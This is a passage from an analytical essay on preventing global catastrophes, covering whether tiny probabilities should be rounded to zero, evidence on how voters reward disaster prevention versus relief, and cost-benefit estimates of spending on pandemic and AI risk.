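Some sceptics object to using expected loss when the probabilities are extremely small. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on bed nets and save 200,000 lives, or spend it on a scheme with a one in a billion chance of preventing human extinction. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the scheme saves eight lives in expectation, so the bed nets are clearly the better choice.

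The result changes if future people count. Bostrom considers a world in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Multiplying that by one in a billion gives 10 million expected lives, fifty times as many as the bed nets would save. By this reasoning, the scheme would take priority over schools, hospitals and every other ordinary programme, even though it would almost certainly achieve nothing.

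If the chance were one in a trillion, the scheme would save only 10,000 lives in expectation, and the bed nets would be a much better choice. But no available evidence could distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of very unlikely outcomes, and that it is sometimes reasonable to round such probabilities down to zero.

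Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues more generally that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because always maximising expected value can make them very likely to end up poor and close to death. In the puzzle of Pascal's Mugging, for example, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However much the victim doubts the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

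### Where to draw the line

Monton's rule needs a threshold, and any particular number looks arbitrary. If the threshold is one in a million, a danger slightly more likely than that counts in full, while one slightly less likely is ignored.

The rule also gives different results depending on how one divides up the risks. Suppose a hundred viruses each have a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a pandemic this year. A government with a threshold of 1 in a million would ignore each virus, but if it treated them as a single risk, the chance would be about 1 in 20,000 and it would have to act.

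Dividing a risk over time causes the same problem. Sunstein mentions a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to about 1%. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, suggests judging seat belts by how much they reduce the overall risk. For a government, this would mean judging a safety policy over all the years it is in force. Otherwise, a catastrophe with a 0.1% yearly chance could fall below a threshold of one in a million, since its chance in any given hour is about 1 in 9 million.

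Ignoring a possibility also leads to bad decisions in cases that should be easy. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that people who give an outcome zero probability will refuse every bet on it. A government that rounded the risk of a planet-wide asteroid disaster down to zero would refuse to pay even $1 for a perfect defence.

These problems are hard to avoid without accepting very strange gambles. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a person with one year to live. The devil offers ten happy years with a probability of 99.9%, and immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, then a thousand, and so on, each time multiplying the reward by ten while barely lowering the odds. After ten trades, the person has a 99% chance of ten billion years. After 50,000, the chance of getting anything is less than 1 in 10²¹.

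Someone who wants to stop must refuse a particular trade, turning down ten times as much life to avoid a tiny increase in risk. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call views "timid" if they refuse such trades however large the reward, and "reckless" if they chase tiny chances of enormous rewards. The only other way out is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Kosonen finds strong arguments both for and against letting tiny chances dominate decisions, and considers the debate unresolved.

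### Thorstad's objections to the calculations

Thorstad accepts expected value and the importance of future people for the sake of argument, but thinks the usual calculations contain mistakes. One concerns Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth 100 million lives. The multiplication is correct, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸. But it assumes an extra 10⁻⁸ chance that humanity survives for the whole billion years, which is 10 million centuries. If r is the risk of extinction per century, humanity must get through every one of them:

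(1 − r)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 10⁻⁸, so r must be below about 0.000002.

Many people who worry about extinction put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting so long, the risk in every century would have to be about 100,000 times lower. People alive today have no control over most of that reduction.

Another mistake is to ignore the other ways in which humanity might die out. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assessed a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its current level. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. In their most favourable model, the programme saved a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad recalculated this with a 20% risk of extinction from all causes in each century, and the cost rose to between $50 and $200, or between $250 and $1,000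 if the programme reduced the risk only in this century. For comparison, he puts the cost of good global health programmes at about $100 per year of life.

In another paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that a higher risk doesn't make prevention more valuable in the way people tend to assume. Let each century of human life be worth v, and let every century carry the same extinction risk r. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, which is only 4v if r is 20%. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by fr. Survival secures this century and the chance of later ones, which together are worth v/r. The gain is therefore

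fr × v/r = fv.

If the risk is the same in every century, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving it would be worth much more if the danger were temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, and let v be the value of a century of human life. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v, and halving this century's risk gains 100v instead of 0.5v. Thorstad calls the idea that the danger is temporary the time of perils hypothesis, and argues that the evidence for it is weak.

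If he is right, claims that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than anything else are mostly wrong. But half a century of life for all humanity is still worth a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk may be valuable. His corrections don't affect calculations that count only people alive today.

### Estimates well above any threshold

The argument about tiny probabilities applies to few of the usual hazards. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives 10⁻²⁰ as an example of a probability that people are tempted to ignore. Even a planet-wrecking asteroid impact has a probability of about one in ten million a year, which is ten trillion times higher. *High risk, low reward* cites Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 2008 survey in which conference participants gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by then.

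These figures rest on judgment and could be badly wrong, but doubting a large estimate doesn't justify a tiny one. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 1% chance that Ord is right to put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over a century, and that otherwise there is no risk. They should still put the risk at 1 in 1,000. With eight billion lives at stake, that means 8 million expected deaths, not counting people not yet born.

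A sceptic could apply the threshold to the difference that one programme makes. A programme that removed 1% of that 1 in 1,000 risk would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Governments do act on smaller risks to individuals, and Sunstein says a risk of 1 in 500,000 deserves a good deal of attention if 200 million people face it. But that risk would kill about 400 people, so a rule that removed it would almost certainly save someone, while the programme would probably save nobody. A government could consistently accept the rule and reject the programme only if its threshold were above 1 in 100,000.

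## How voters respond to spending on prevention

The electoral explanation of neglect depends on the claim that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for prevention. Election returns mostly support this claim, but surveys mostly contradict it. Nearly all of this research concerns floods, storms and epidemics of ordinary size, so even a clear answer would only partly settle how voters respond to spending on preventing global catastrophes.

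### Votes in American counties

The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra, who compared federal spending with votes in almost every American county at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county they added up three years of spending before the election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from what they call preparedness, such as flood defences and firefighter training. They then estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party:

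vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ damage + β₂ relief + β₃ preparedness + β₄ previous vote share + error

The county effect covers lasting features of a place, such as its loyalty to one party or its position on a flood plain. The year effect covers anything that moves the whole country, such as a recession. If a county usually gives the president's party 52% and the party is down three points nationally, the expected result is 49%. If such counties tend to give it 50% when they receive unusually large relief payments, the extra point counts as the effect of relief.

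When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. At that rate, one extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Given the margin of error, the same tenfold rise in preparedness spending would gain the party at most about 0.1 points. The analysis still found no reward for preparedness when any one of the five elections was left out.

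Federal spending was just as lopsided. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1. This is what one would expect if politicians followed votes, but it doesn't prove they did, because any government has to spend more on relief when disasters get worse.

The $195 million came to about 70 cents a year for each American, so voters may have had too little to notice. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that larger projects won votes. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either, even though voters could hardly have credited the wrong president for them. Earlier preparedness also didn't help the president's party when a disaster later struck.

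Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, though the finding is usually described more broadly. Relief that went to communities, for example to clear debris, had no measurable effect. Since just 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, the data can't show how voters would respond to, say, a grant for strengthening their own roof. Voters may reward direct payments whether they come before or after a disaster.

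It is also hard to be sure that the relief caused the votes. Presidents sent a county about 1.8% more relief for each extra point of support at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra's equation controls for past support, but much the same pattern would appear if the White House sent money to places where it already expected to gain votes.

### Where the $15 estimate comes from

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that $1 of preparedness avoids about $15 of later damage, a figure that many other writers repeat. They began by comparing each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending over the two previous election cycles. Spending 1% more reduced damage by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million. The extra 1% of spending cost about $6.7 million. Therefore, each dollar avoided

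$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

of damage in one cycle. A flood wall keeps working after that, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% wear and 4% interest a year, which over four years come to 26% and 17%. The value of all future savings is then

$7.37 ÷ (1.26 × 1.17 − 1) ≈ $15.

The savings are worth about $5.00 today for the first cycle, $3.40 for the next, $2.30 for the one after that, and so on.

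The $15 figure is quite uncertain. The standard error of the 0.105% estimate alone implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The assumed rate of wear is based on manufacturing equipment, and dams may last longer. If the rate were 2% a year, the figure would be $28, and at 12% it would be $9. Governments also tend to spend more on preparedness in places that have just had a disaster, where damage would probably fall next time anyway. Without an adjustment for this, the figure would have been nearly $20.

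A smaller, technical problem is how Healy and Malhotra measured spending. They added one to the dollars per person before taking the logarithm, which let them include counties that received nothing. But where spending is only a dollar or two per person, a 1% increase in spending raises that sum by much less than 1%. Correcting for this would lower the $15 to about $11 for a county with average spending and damage.

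The $15 is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund. If it picked the most urgent ones, an additional dollar will do less good, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. But they counted only damage to property and crops, so the figure leaves out any lives saved. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* cites a similar figure from the US Chamber of Commerce, $13 saved per dollar spent, which includes wider economic costs.

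It is reasonable to conclude that this kind of spending repaid several times its cost, but not that it repaid close to 15 times its cost. Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending another $1 per person, or $291 million, would have left the public about $4 billion better off. These findings don't apply to global catastrophes, because the method needs thousands of observations of damage with more and less preparation, and there are none for an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war.

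### Votes after a disaster

Several European studies have found that disasters can help incumbents. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, reports that incumbents who promised money for rebuilding benefited after Germany's 2021 floods. Bocconi's *Vaia and the Ballot Box* describes a study of a storm in Italy by Simone Cremaschi and Piero Stanig. The storm helped the Lega, a party sceptical about climate change, because voters' approval of the response outweighed any new concern for the environment.

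But incumbents can also gain votes after a disaster without doing much to earn them. *How COVID-19 affects voting for incumbents* (2024) examined the French local elections of 2020, held as the virus was beginning to spread. Incumbents of both left and right gained votes in the places it hit hardest, although nobody could reasonably hold them responsible for the outbreak so early. A rise in the incumbent vote after a disaster may therefore reflect a wish for stability as much as gratitude for relief.

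Researchers also disagree about how long such effects last. In a 2025 study of US mayors, only disasters just before an election raised the incumbent's vote, but Hartmann cites research by Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller in which the gains from relief lasted several years. If voters' memories are short, prevention is at a further disadvantage, because a flood wall seldom stops a flood in the month before an election.

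Another difficulty is that politicians who expect to lose may not run again, so those who do are unrepresentative. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) studied disasters, prevention and re-election in French municipalities between 2008 and 2020. It used a Heckman model, a standard way to correct for cases that are not missing at random. Healy and Malhotra's study largely avoids the problem because it follows the president's party, which always fields a candidate.

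### What people say they want

In an April 2026 paper in the *Journal of Politics*, Gilens and colleagues object that election results can't show what voters want if voters don't know what the government spent. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in the federal government also put prevention first. By 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, support for putting prevention first had fallen by only about five points.

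They also ran an experiment in which participants imagined a state governor running for re-election. Participants said how likely they were to vote for the governor if he or she had raised prevention spending, had not raised it, had raised relief spending, or had not raised it. Participants read that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. On a scale from 0 to 1, raising prevention spending lifted the average answer from 0.44 to 0.57, while raising relief spending lifted it only from 0.45 to 0.48. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

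This is almost the opposite of the county results, and the questions probably explain some of the difference. The survey described prevention as spending in advance "to prevent a future disaster", which makes it sound certain to work. Before judging the governors, participants also read arguments for each side, including that $1 of prevention saves $15 and that prevention money is easier to misspend. Real voters rarely hear either argument. The imaginary governor also had no party and no opponent, although participants were told whether to imagine having voted for the governor last time.

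Other surveys find people more evenly divided. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked Americans to split $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median person gave 48% to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino interpret this as public reluctance, while Gilens and colleagues interpret it as support because the government spends a far smaller share on preparation. The second reading is reasonable, but people with no opinion might also split the money about equally.

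Some participants first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Reading this raised the average amount given to preparation from about $44 million to $50 million, which was still only half the money.

Bechtel and Mannino also described a town whose river floods about once in ten years. A dam would reduce the damage from each flood by $20 million, or an average of $2 million a year. Even when the dam cost $2 million, and so would typically pay for itself in a year, more than 30% of people opposed it or were indifferent. Support was lower at higher prices.

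In a more recent experiment, *Prevention or relief?* (2026), Americans read about an imaginary community at risk of flooding and each rated one policy for it. They did not support relief more than prevention. They preferred prevention when the residents did not cooperate with government policies, mainly because they were less willing to pay for those residents' relief. The surveys differ on how strongly people favour prevention, but none shows the clear preference for relief that the county results seem to imply.

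### Whether the answers are sincere

People may praise prevention in a survey because it sounds responsible. To address this possibility, Gilens and colleagues asked participants to write down their thoughts about disaster spending before mentioning the distinction between prevention and relief. About 30% mentioned something related to prevention, and 33% something related to relief. This suggests that some participants thought of prevention without being prompted, though the prevention figure included any mention of vaccines or climate change, and vaccines were widely discussed in 2021.

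They also tested whether people would change their minds. Average agreement with putting prevention first was 0.80 out of 1 among people who had read only the arguments for it, and 0.72 among those who had also read the arguments for relief. Agreement with putting relief first fell by a similar amount, from 0.61 to 0.55. Many people would evidently agree with either statement, depending on what they had just read, but they agreed more with the one for prevention.

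The only check that used real votes was a search by Gilens and colleagues for state ballot measures about natural disasters between 1990 and 2022, which found twelve. Legislatures had put eleven of them to voters at general elections, and nine of those (82%) passed, compared with a usual rate of 75% for such measures. With so few cases, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Some of the measures had little to do with prevention. One in Louisiana let the state use a reserve fund for its costs after federally declared disasters, which is closer to relief.

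The largest measure that passed was a $4 billion bond for flood defences in California in 2006. In a poll two weeks earlier, 60% of voters with an opinion supported it, and it passed with 64% of the vote. In Los Angeles County, 67% voted in favour, although most of the money was for levees hundreds of kilometres away. Healy and Malhotra attribute much of this support to Hurricane Katrina. The hurricane had flooded New Orleans the year before, and the measure's supporters mentioned it on the ballot.

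These votes are good evidence that people will pay for prevention when asked directly, but not that they will reward a politician for it. A ballot measure states the policy and its cost, while a voter choosing between two candidates has to know what each one did about prevention and care about that more than about the economy or party loyalty.

### Whether voters know who protected them

The two sets of results would be consistent if voters like prevention but rarely learn who provided it, since a candidate experiment gives participants that information. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation.

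The American programme Project Impact offers some support. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and worked with local businesses and community leaders to involve the public. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote shifted 1.9% more towards the Democrats, who held the presidency, in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the agency did not choose the communities at random.

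Voters can also form opinions about prevention after a disaster has tested it. Gilens and colleagues cite a study of a large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents surveyed thought government policy had made their neighbourhood either more or less prepared, and these opinions were linked to whether they opposed the mayor. Hartmann cites research which found that voters in Brazil rewarded the president's party for both preparedness and relief after droughts, though relief had a larger and more reliable effect.

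The county results are harder to explain by voters' ignorance. If ignorance were the whole problem, one might expect the biggest projects to win at least a few votes, and they didn't. But even a large project can go unnoticed, and Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage. Their finding about community relief is stronger evidence that ignorance isn't the whole problem. People can see workers clearing debris from their street, yet this kind of relief won no votes either. Some voters may know what the government did and still reward only money that reaches them personally.

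Hartmann's experiment in Malawi suggests another obstacle. In November 2018, 810 people in 36 villages each compared six pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament. They were told whether each candidate had worked hard on a disaster plan and, separately, whether the plan had limited the damage from a flood, along with similar details about relief. Villagers rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparation. But a plan that had limited the damage won a candidate about as much support as a donation to the village.

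Informing voters about who paid for prevention may therefore not be enough, because they may doubt that it works. Such doubts can change, since participants who happened to see more successful plans gave candidates more credit for effort. In real life, though, voters get no reliable statement that a plan limited the damage. Frequent floods had also given the villagers many chances to see plans fail.

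### What politicians believe about voters

Even if voters would reward prevention, that will only affect politicians' decisions if politicians believe it. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the American public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. People who learned what their state spent, and what past disasters had cost it, wanted about six times as much spending on both preparedness and relief. Legislators were also open to spending more on preparedness, but said they responded less to attentive voters' wishes about preparedness than about relief.

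Gilens and colleagues conclude from this research that legislators misjudge their constituents' opinions, and they are probably right. But a legislator who cares about re-election needs to know how people vote, and Healy and Malhotra's results would justify focusing more on relief. Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, goes further in the Georgia Tech article, saying that officials who expect no reward for prevention are wrong. The candidate experiment alone is too weak to support such a confident statement.

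Publicity may influence officials directly. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment in which some local politicians learned that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. These politicians became more willing to support repairs that required a large tax increase. This fits the idea that politicians neglect prevention partly because they think the public isn't paying attention.

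Local officials may also avoid prevention to protect house prices. Magontier (2020), in *Does media coverage affect governments' preparation for natural disasters?*, points out that raising roads or building storm shelters may alert homebuyers to a danger they had not noticed. A mayor might put off the work for this reason, even if residents would like to be safer. Newspaper coverage of storms could weaken this motive, since buyers would learn of the danger anyway. The problem hardly arises for global catastrophes, because a vaccine factory or an asteroid telescope doesn't mark any particular town as dangerous.

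### How to tell polite answers from ignorance

Researchers could better test the main explanations by telling randomly chosen voters what their actual representative had spent on prevention, and then comparing official election results. The explanations predict different outcomes for this experiment. More surveys of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

| Why prevention wins few votes | Voters learn who paid for it | Voters also learn that it worked |
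|---|---|---|
| Survey answers are mere politeness | No gain | No gain |
| Voters don't know who provided it | Gain | Perhaps a larger gain |
| Voters doubt that it works | Little gain | Gain |
| Voters reward only personal payments | No gain | No gain |

Such a test is practical. Suppose researchers send leaflets to 500 voting districts and none to another 500, and the change in the incumbent's vote typically varies by five points from one district to the next. They could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.9 points, slightly more than Healy and Malhotra's estimate for a rise in relief from $1 to $10 per person. Detecting a smaller effect would require more districts.

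Researchers could not use the leaflets to distinguish politeness from a preference for personal payments, because either would lead to no gain. They would need to compare prevention that benefits a whole town, such as a flood wall, with grants that households spend on their own safety. If only the grants won votes, how people receive the benefit would matter more than when they receive it.

### How far the findings extend to global catastrophes

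Voters regularly get to judge how leaders handle floods and storms. In Healy and Malhotra's data, 95% of county election results came within three years after an event that did at least $50,000 of damage. No voter has comparable experience of an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, and some of the findings apply to such events better than others.

The finding that voters reward relief spending applies least well to global catastrophes, because afterward there might be few unharmed taxpayers to fund relief and no election for some time. A leader who lets a flood happen can still win votes by paying for repairs, but could hardly plan to do the same after a nuclear war.

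Voters probably also fail to reward governments for spending on preventing global catastrophes. This tendency may be even stronger than it is for smaller disasters, because voters might never see proof that the spending worked, and such proof mattered a great deal to the villagers in Malawi. This is an inference from studies of how voters treat smaller disasters, none of which tested it on a global catastrophe.

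Survey respondents support prevention for at least one global catastrophic risk, pandemics. In 2021, Gilens and colleagues found that 67% of the people they surveyed preferred spending in advance to prevent a future pandemic. In 2023, the researchers randomly varied whether they asked about natural or public health disasters, and people were about seven percentage points more likely to prioritize prevention when asked about public health. But all the respondents had recently lived through Covid-19, so the results are much weaker evidence of how people view dangers that most of them have never experienced.

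Personal experience may matter less than one would expect. Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had been through a disaster did not want to spend a larger share on preparation than others did, and neither did people in counties with more recorded damage. Patient people wanted to spend a share about two percentage points larger. But even people who had never been in a flood had seen one on the news, so the comparison can't show how people respond to an event that has never happened to anyone.

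Interest in prevention can also fade quickly after a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the fall. But if concern can fade so fast in a city that has just flooded, a near miss with an asteroid is unlikely to hold voters' attention for decades.

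Few surveys ask directly about global catastrophes. In the one by Coleman and colleagues, Americans wanted more spending on preventing human extinction but gave the issue a fairly low priority. Politicians might therefore gain no votes from such spending, because people can support a policy without letting it decide their vote. Researchers could learn more cheaply by adapting the candidate experiment about governors to describe a president who had raised taxes to pay for asteroid defence or tighter laboratory controls.

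## How far spending falls short of what cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments can use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes. It compares the cost of a policy with the money value of the harm it should avoid. American agencies have had to apply it to major regulations since the 1980s, so it offers a test of neglect that governments already accept. Several economists and philosophers have applied it to global catastrophes and concluded that rich countries spend far too little on prevention. The calculations are short, and most of the disagreement is about their inputs.

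### Measuring a shortfall

A shortfall is the gap between what a government spends and what it should spend. Spending should rise until the next dollar buys only a dollar of benefit. Suppose the first $10 billion spent on a programme avoids $100 billion of expected harm, the second $10 billion avoids $30 billion, and the third avoids $5 billion. A government that spends nothing on the programme has a shortfall of $20 billion. It should not spend the third $10 billion, even though the full $30 billion would avoid $135 billion of expected harm.

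Most of the harm in a global catastrophe is death, so the analysis needs a money value for preventing one. The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay for small reductions in risk, for example when they buy smoke alarms or demand higher wages for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The benefit of a programme is then

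people protected × reduction in each person's risk of death × value of a statistical life.

For 330 million Americans, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points and $10 million per life, this gives

330,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion.

The example is only illustrative, because nobody has shown that any programme would reduce the risk by that much. The table changes one input at a time.

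| Change | Benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $3.3 trillion |
| The country has 33 million people | $330 billion |
| The risk falls by 0.01 points | $330 billion |
| The risk falls by 0.001 points | $33 billion |
| A life is worth $7 million | $2.3 trillion |
| A life is worth $16.5 million | $5.4 trillion |
| The benefit comes in ten years, discounted at 3% a year | $2.5 trillion |
| The benefit comes in ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $1.7 trillion |

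The values of $7 million and $16.5 million are roughly the ends of the range that the US Department of Transportation used for 2021, and they differ by little more than a factor of two. But estimates of how far a programme would reduce the risk can easily differ by a factor of a hundred. A country with a small population also gets much less from the same programme than one with a large population.

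### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make the most detailed case for more spending. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

Their probabilities come mostly from Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley use his 5% estimate for a full-scale war, which could kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. (Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is only 0.1%.) If the three dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is

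1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%.

That is about 1.85% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion out of 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in one within ten years would be about 1%. Shulman and Thornley put that at roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then list measures the United States could fund, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most worrying virus families, safer laboratories, AI safety research, and a network to monitor wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. The network alone would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. The full list would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion.

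Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole programme would cut the ten-year chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. To be cautious, they suppose that the government pays everything today and gets the whole benefit in ten years, and they discount at 7% a year:

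$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

So the benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, on assumptions they chose to be unfavourable. Their best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The result depends on the choice of $7 million. Health economists often use a threshold of $50,000 for a year of healthy life to judge medical treatments. Shulman and Thornley object that this threshold is decades out of date, and calculate that at $100,000 the benefit would be about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000 it would be about $206 billion, and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test unless it cut the risk by about 0.2 percentage points.

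### Leaving future generations out

Shulman and Thornley estimate that 80% of the years of American life saved would go to people already alive. That share of the benefit is worth $517 billion, still more than the programme costs. A voter who cared nothing about future generations would therefore have reason to support it.

Shulman and Thornley think arguments based on trillions of future people demand too much of governments. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future people would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley want advocates of future generations to ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports.

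They also think this would achieve almost as much. The best projects for saving people alive today are mostly also the best for preventing extinction, and each later project adds less because its effects overlap with those of earlier ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance would reduce that risk by 0.5 percentage points, and so would a detection network that halves the second. Once one is in place, adding the other would reduce the risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

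Refuges are an exception because, although a well-stocked bunker might let a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation, it would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would count as a benefit the amount people are willing to pay for refuges out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year. Their programme averages up to $40 billion a year, so the annual shortfall would be in the tens of billions. But a programme can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole while parts of it fail. About $300 billion of the $320 billion would go to pandemics, although they estimate that AI accounts for more than half of the risk. On the unfavourable assumptions,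 the pandemic measures must remove about 15% of the decade's risk from engineered pandemics to pay for themselves, while the $10 billion for AI must remove only about 0.15% of the risk from AI.

The pandemic measures have a second justification, which needs no estimate of unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion by one calculation. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly chance is roughly 1%. Cutting it to 0.8% would be worth

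0.2% × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year,

slightly more than the measures cost. One pandemic a century is a rough basis for a probability, but the harm of Covid-19 is at least a matter of record. This is the strongest part of the case, and it concerns a disaster far smaller than the ones Shulman and Thornley set out to prevent.

### Posner's precedent and Jones's larger numbers

Shulman and Thornley name Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe* as a precedent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI, uses his method to price human extinction, valuing each life at $50,000. It also uses a second method, which counts all the world's wealth as lost. Together, the two methods give a range of $487 trillion to $600 trillion. Even a one in a million yearly chance of losing $600 trillion is an expected loss of $600 million a year.

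A value of $50,000 is 1/200 of the usual American figure and would cut the $3.3 trillion in the example to $16.5 billion. That would still pay for a lot of research, but not for Shulman and Thornley's programme.

The largest numbers come from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025). He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He notes that many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

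Jones then builds a model of a selfish generation that chooses between consumption and safety. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If the country spends a share s of GDP every year for ten years, it removes

1 − 0.5¹⁰ˢ

of the removable risk. The model's best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

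These results look much too high, even on Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, but cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare one year's lost consumption with the effect of ten years' spending. If the full cost were counted, the best budget in the main case would be zero, because even the first $1,000 a person would buy only about $400 worth of safety.

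Jones also gives a simpler estimate. He assumes that 1% more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its level, and he values the rest of an average life at 180 years of consumption:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

He reads this as 1.8% of GDP a year, but spread over the ten years of spending, it comes to about 0.18% a year, or around $56 billion. That is still hundreds of times what Shulman and Thornley think the United States spends on catastrophic AI risk.

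In January 2026 Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, though he said he couldn't give the exact number. Spending that much is justified only if the risk is higher, or the projects work better, than his main case assumes. But his basic point doesn't depend on the model. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth a great deal, so any project that removes much of that risk cheaply is worth funding.

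### When expected loss has no limit

All these calculations multiply a probability by a loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the loss must have a finite average, a condition most of the calculations omit. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the losses from some catastrophes may not have one.

Weitzman was writing about climate change. Scientists have little data on extreme warming, so they must estimate both the average outcome and how widely outcomes could vary. Uncertainty about that spread makes the tail fatter. Weitzman combined a fat tail with the standard assumption that a loss hurts people more the poorer they already are.

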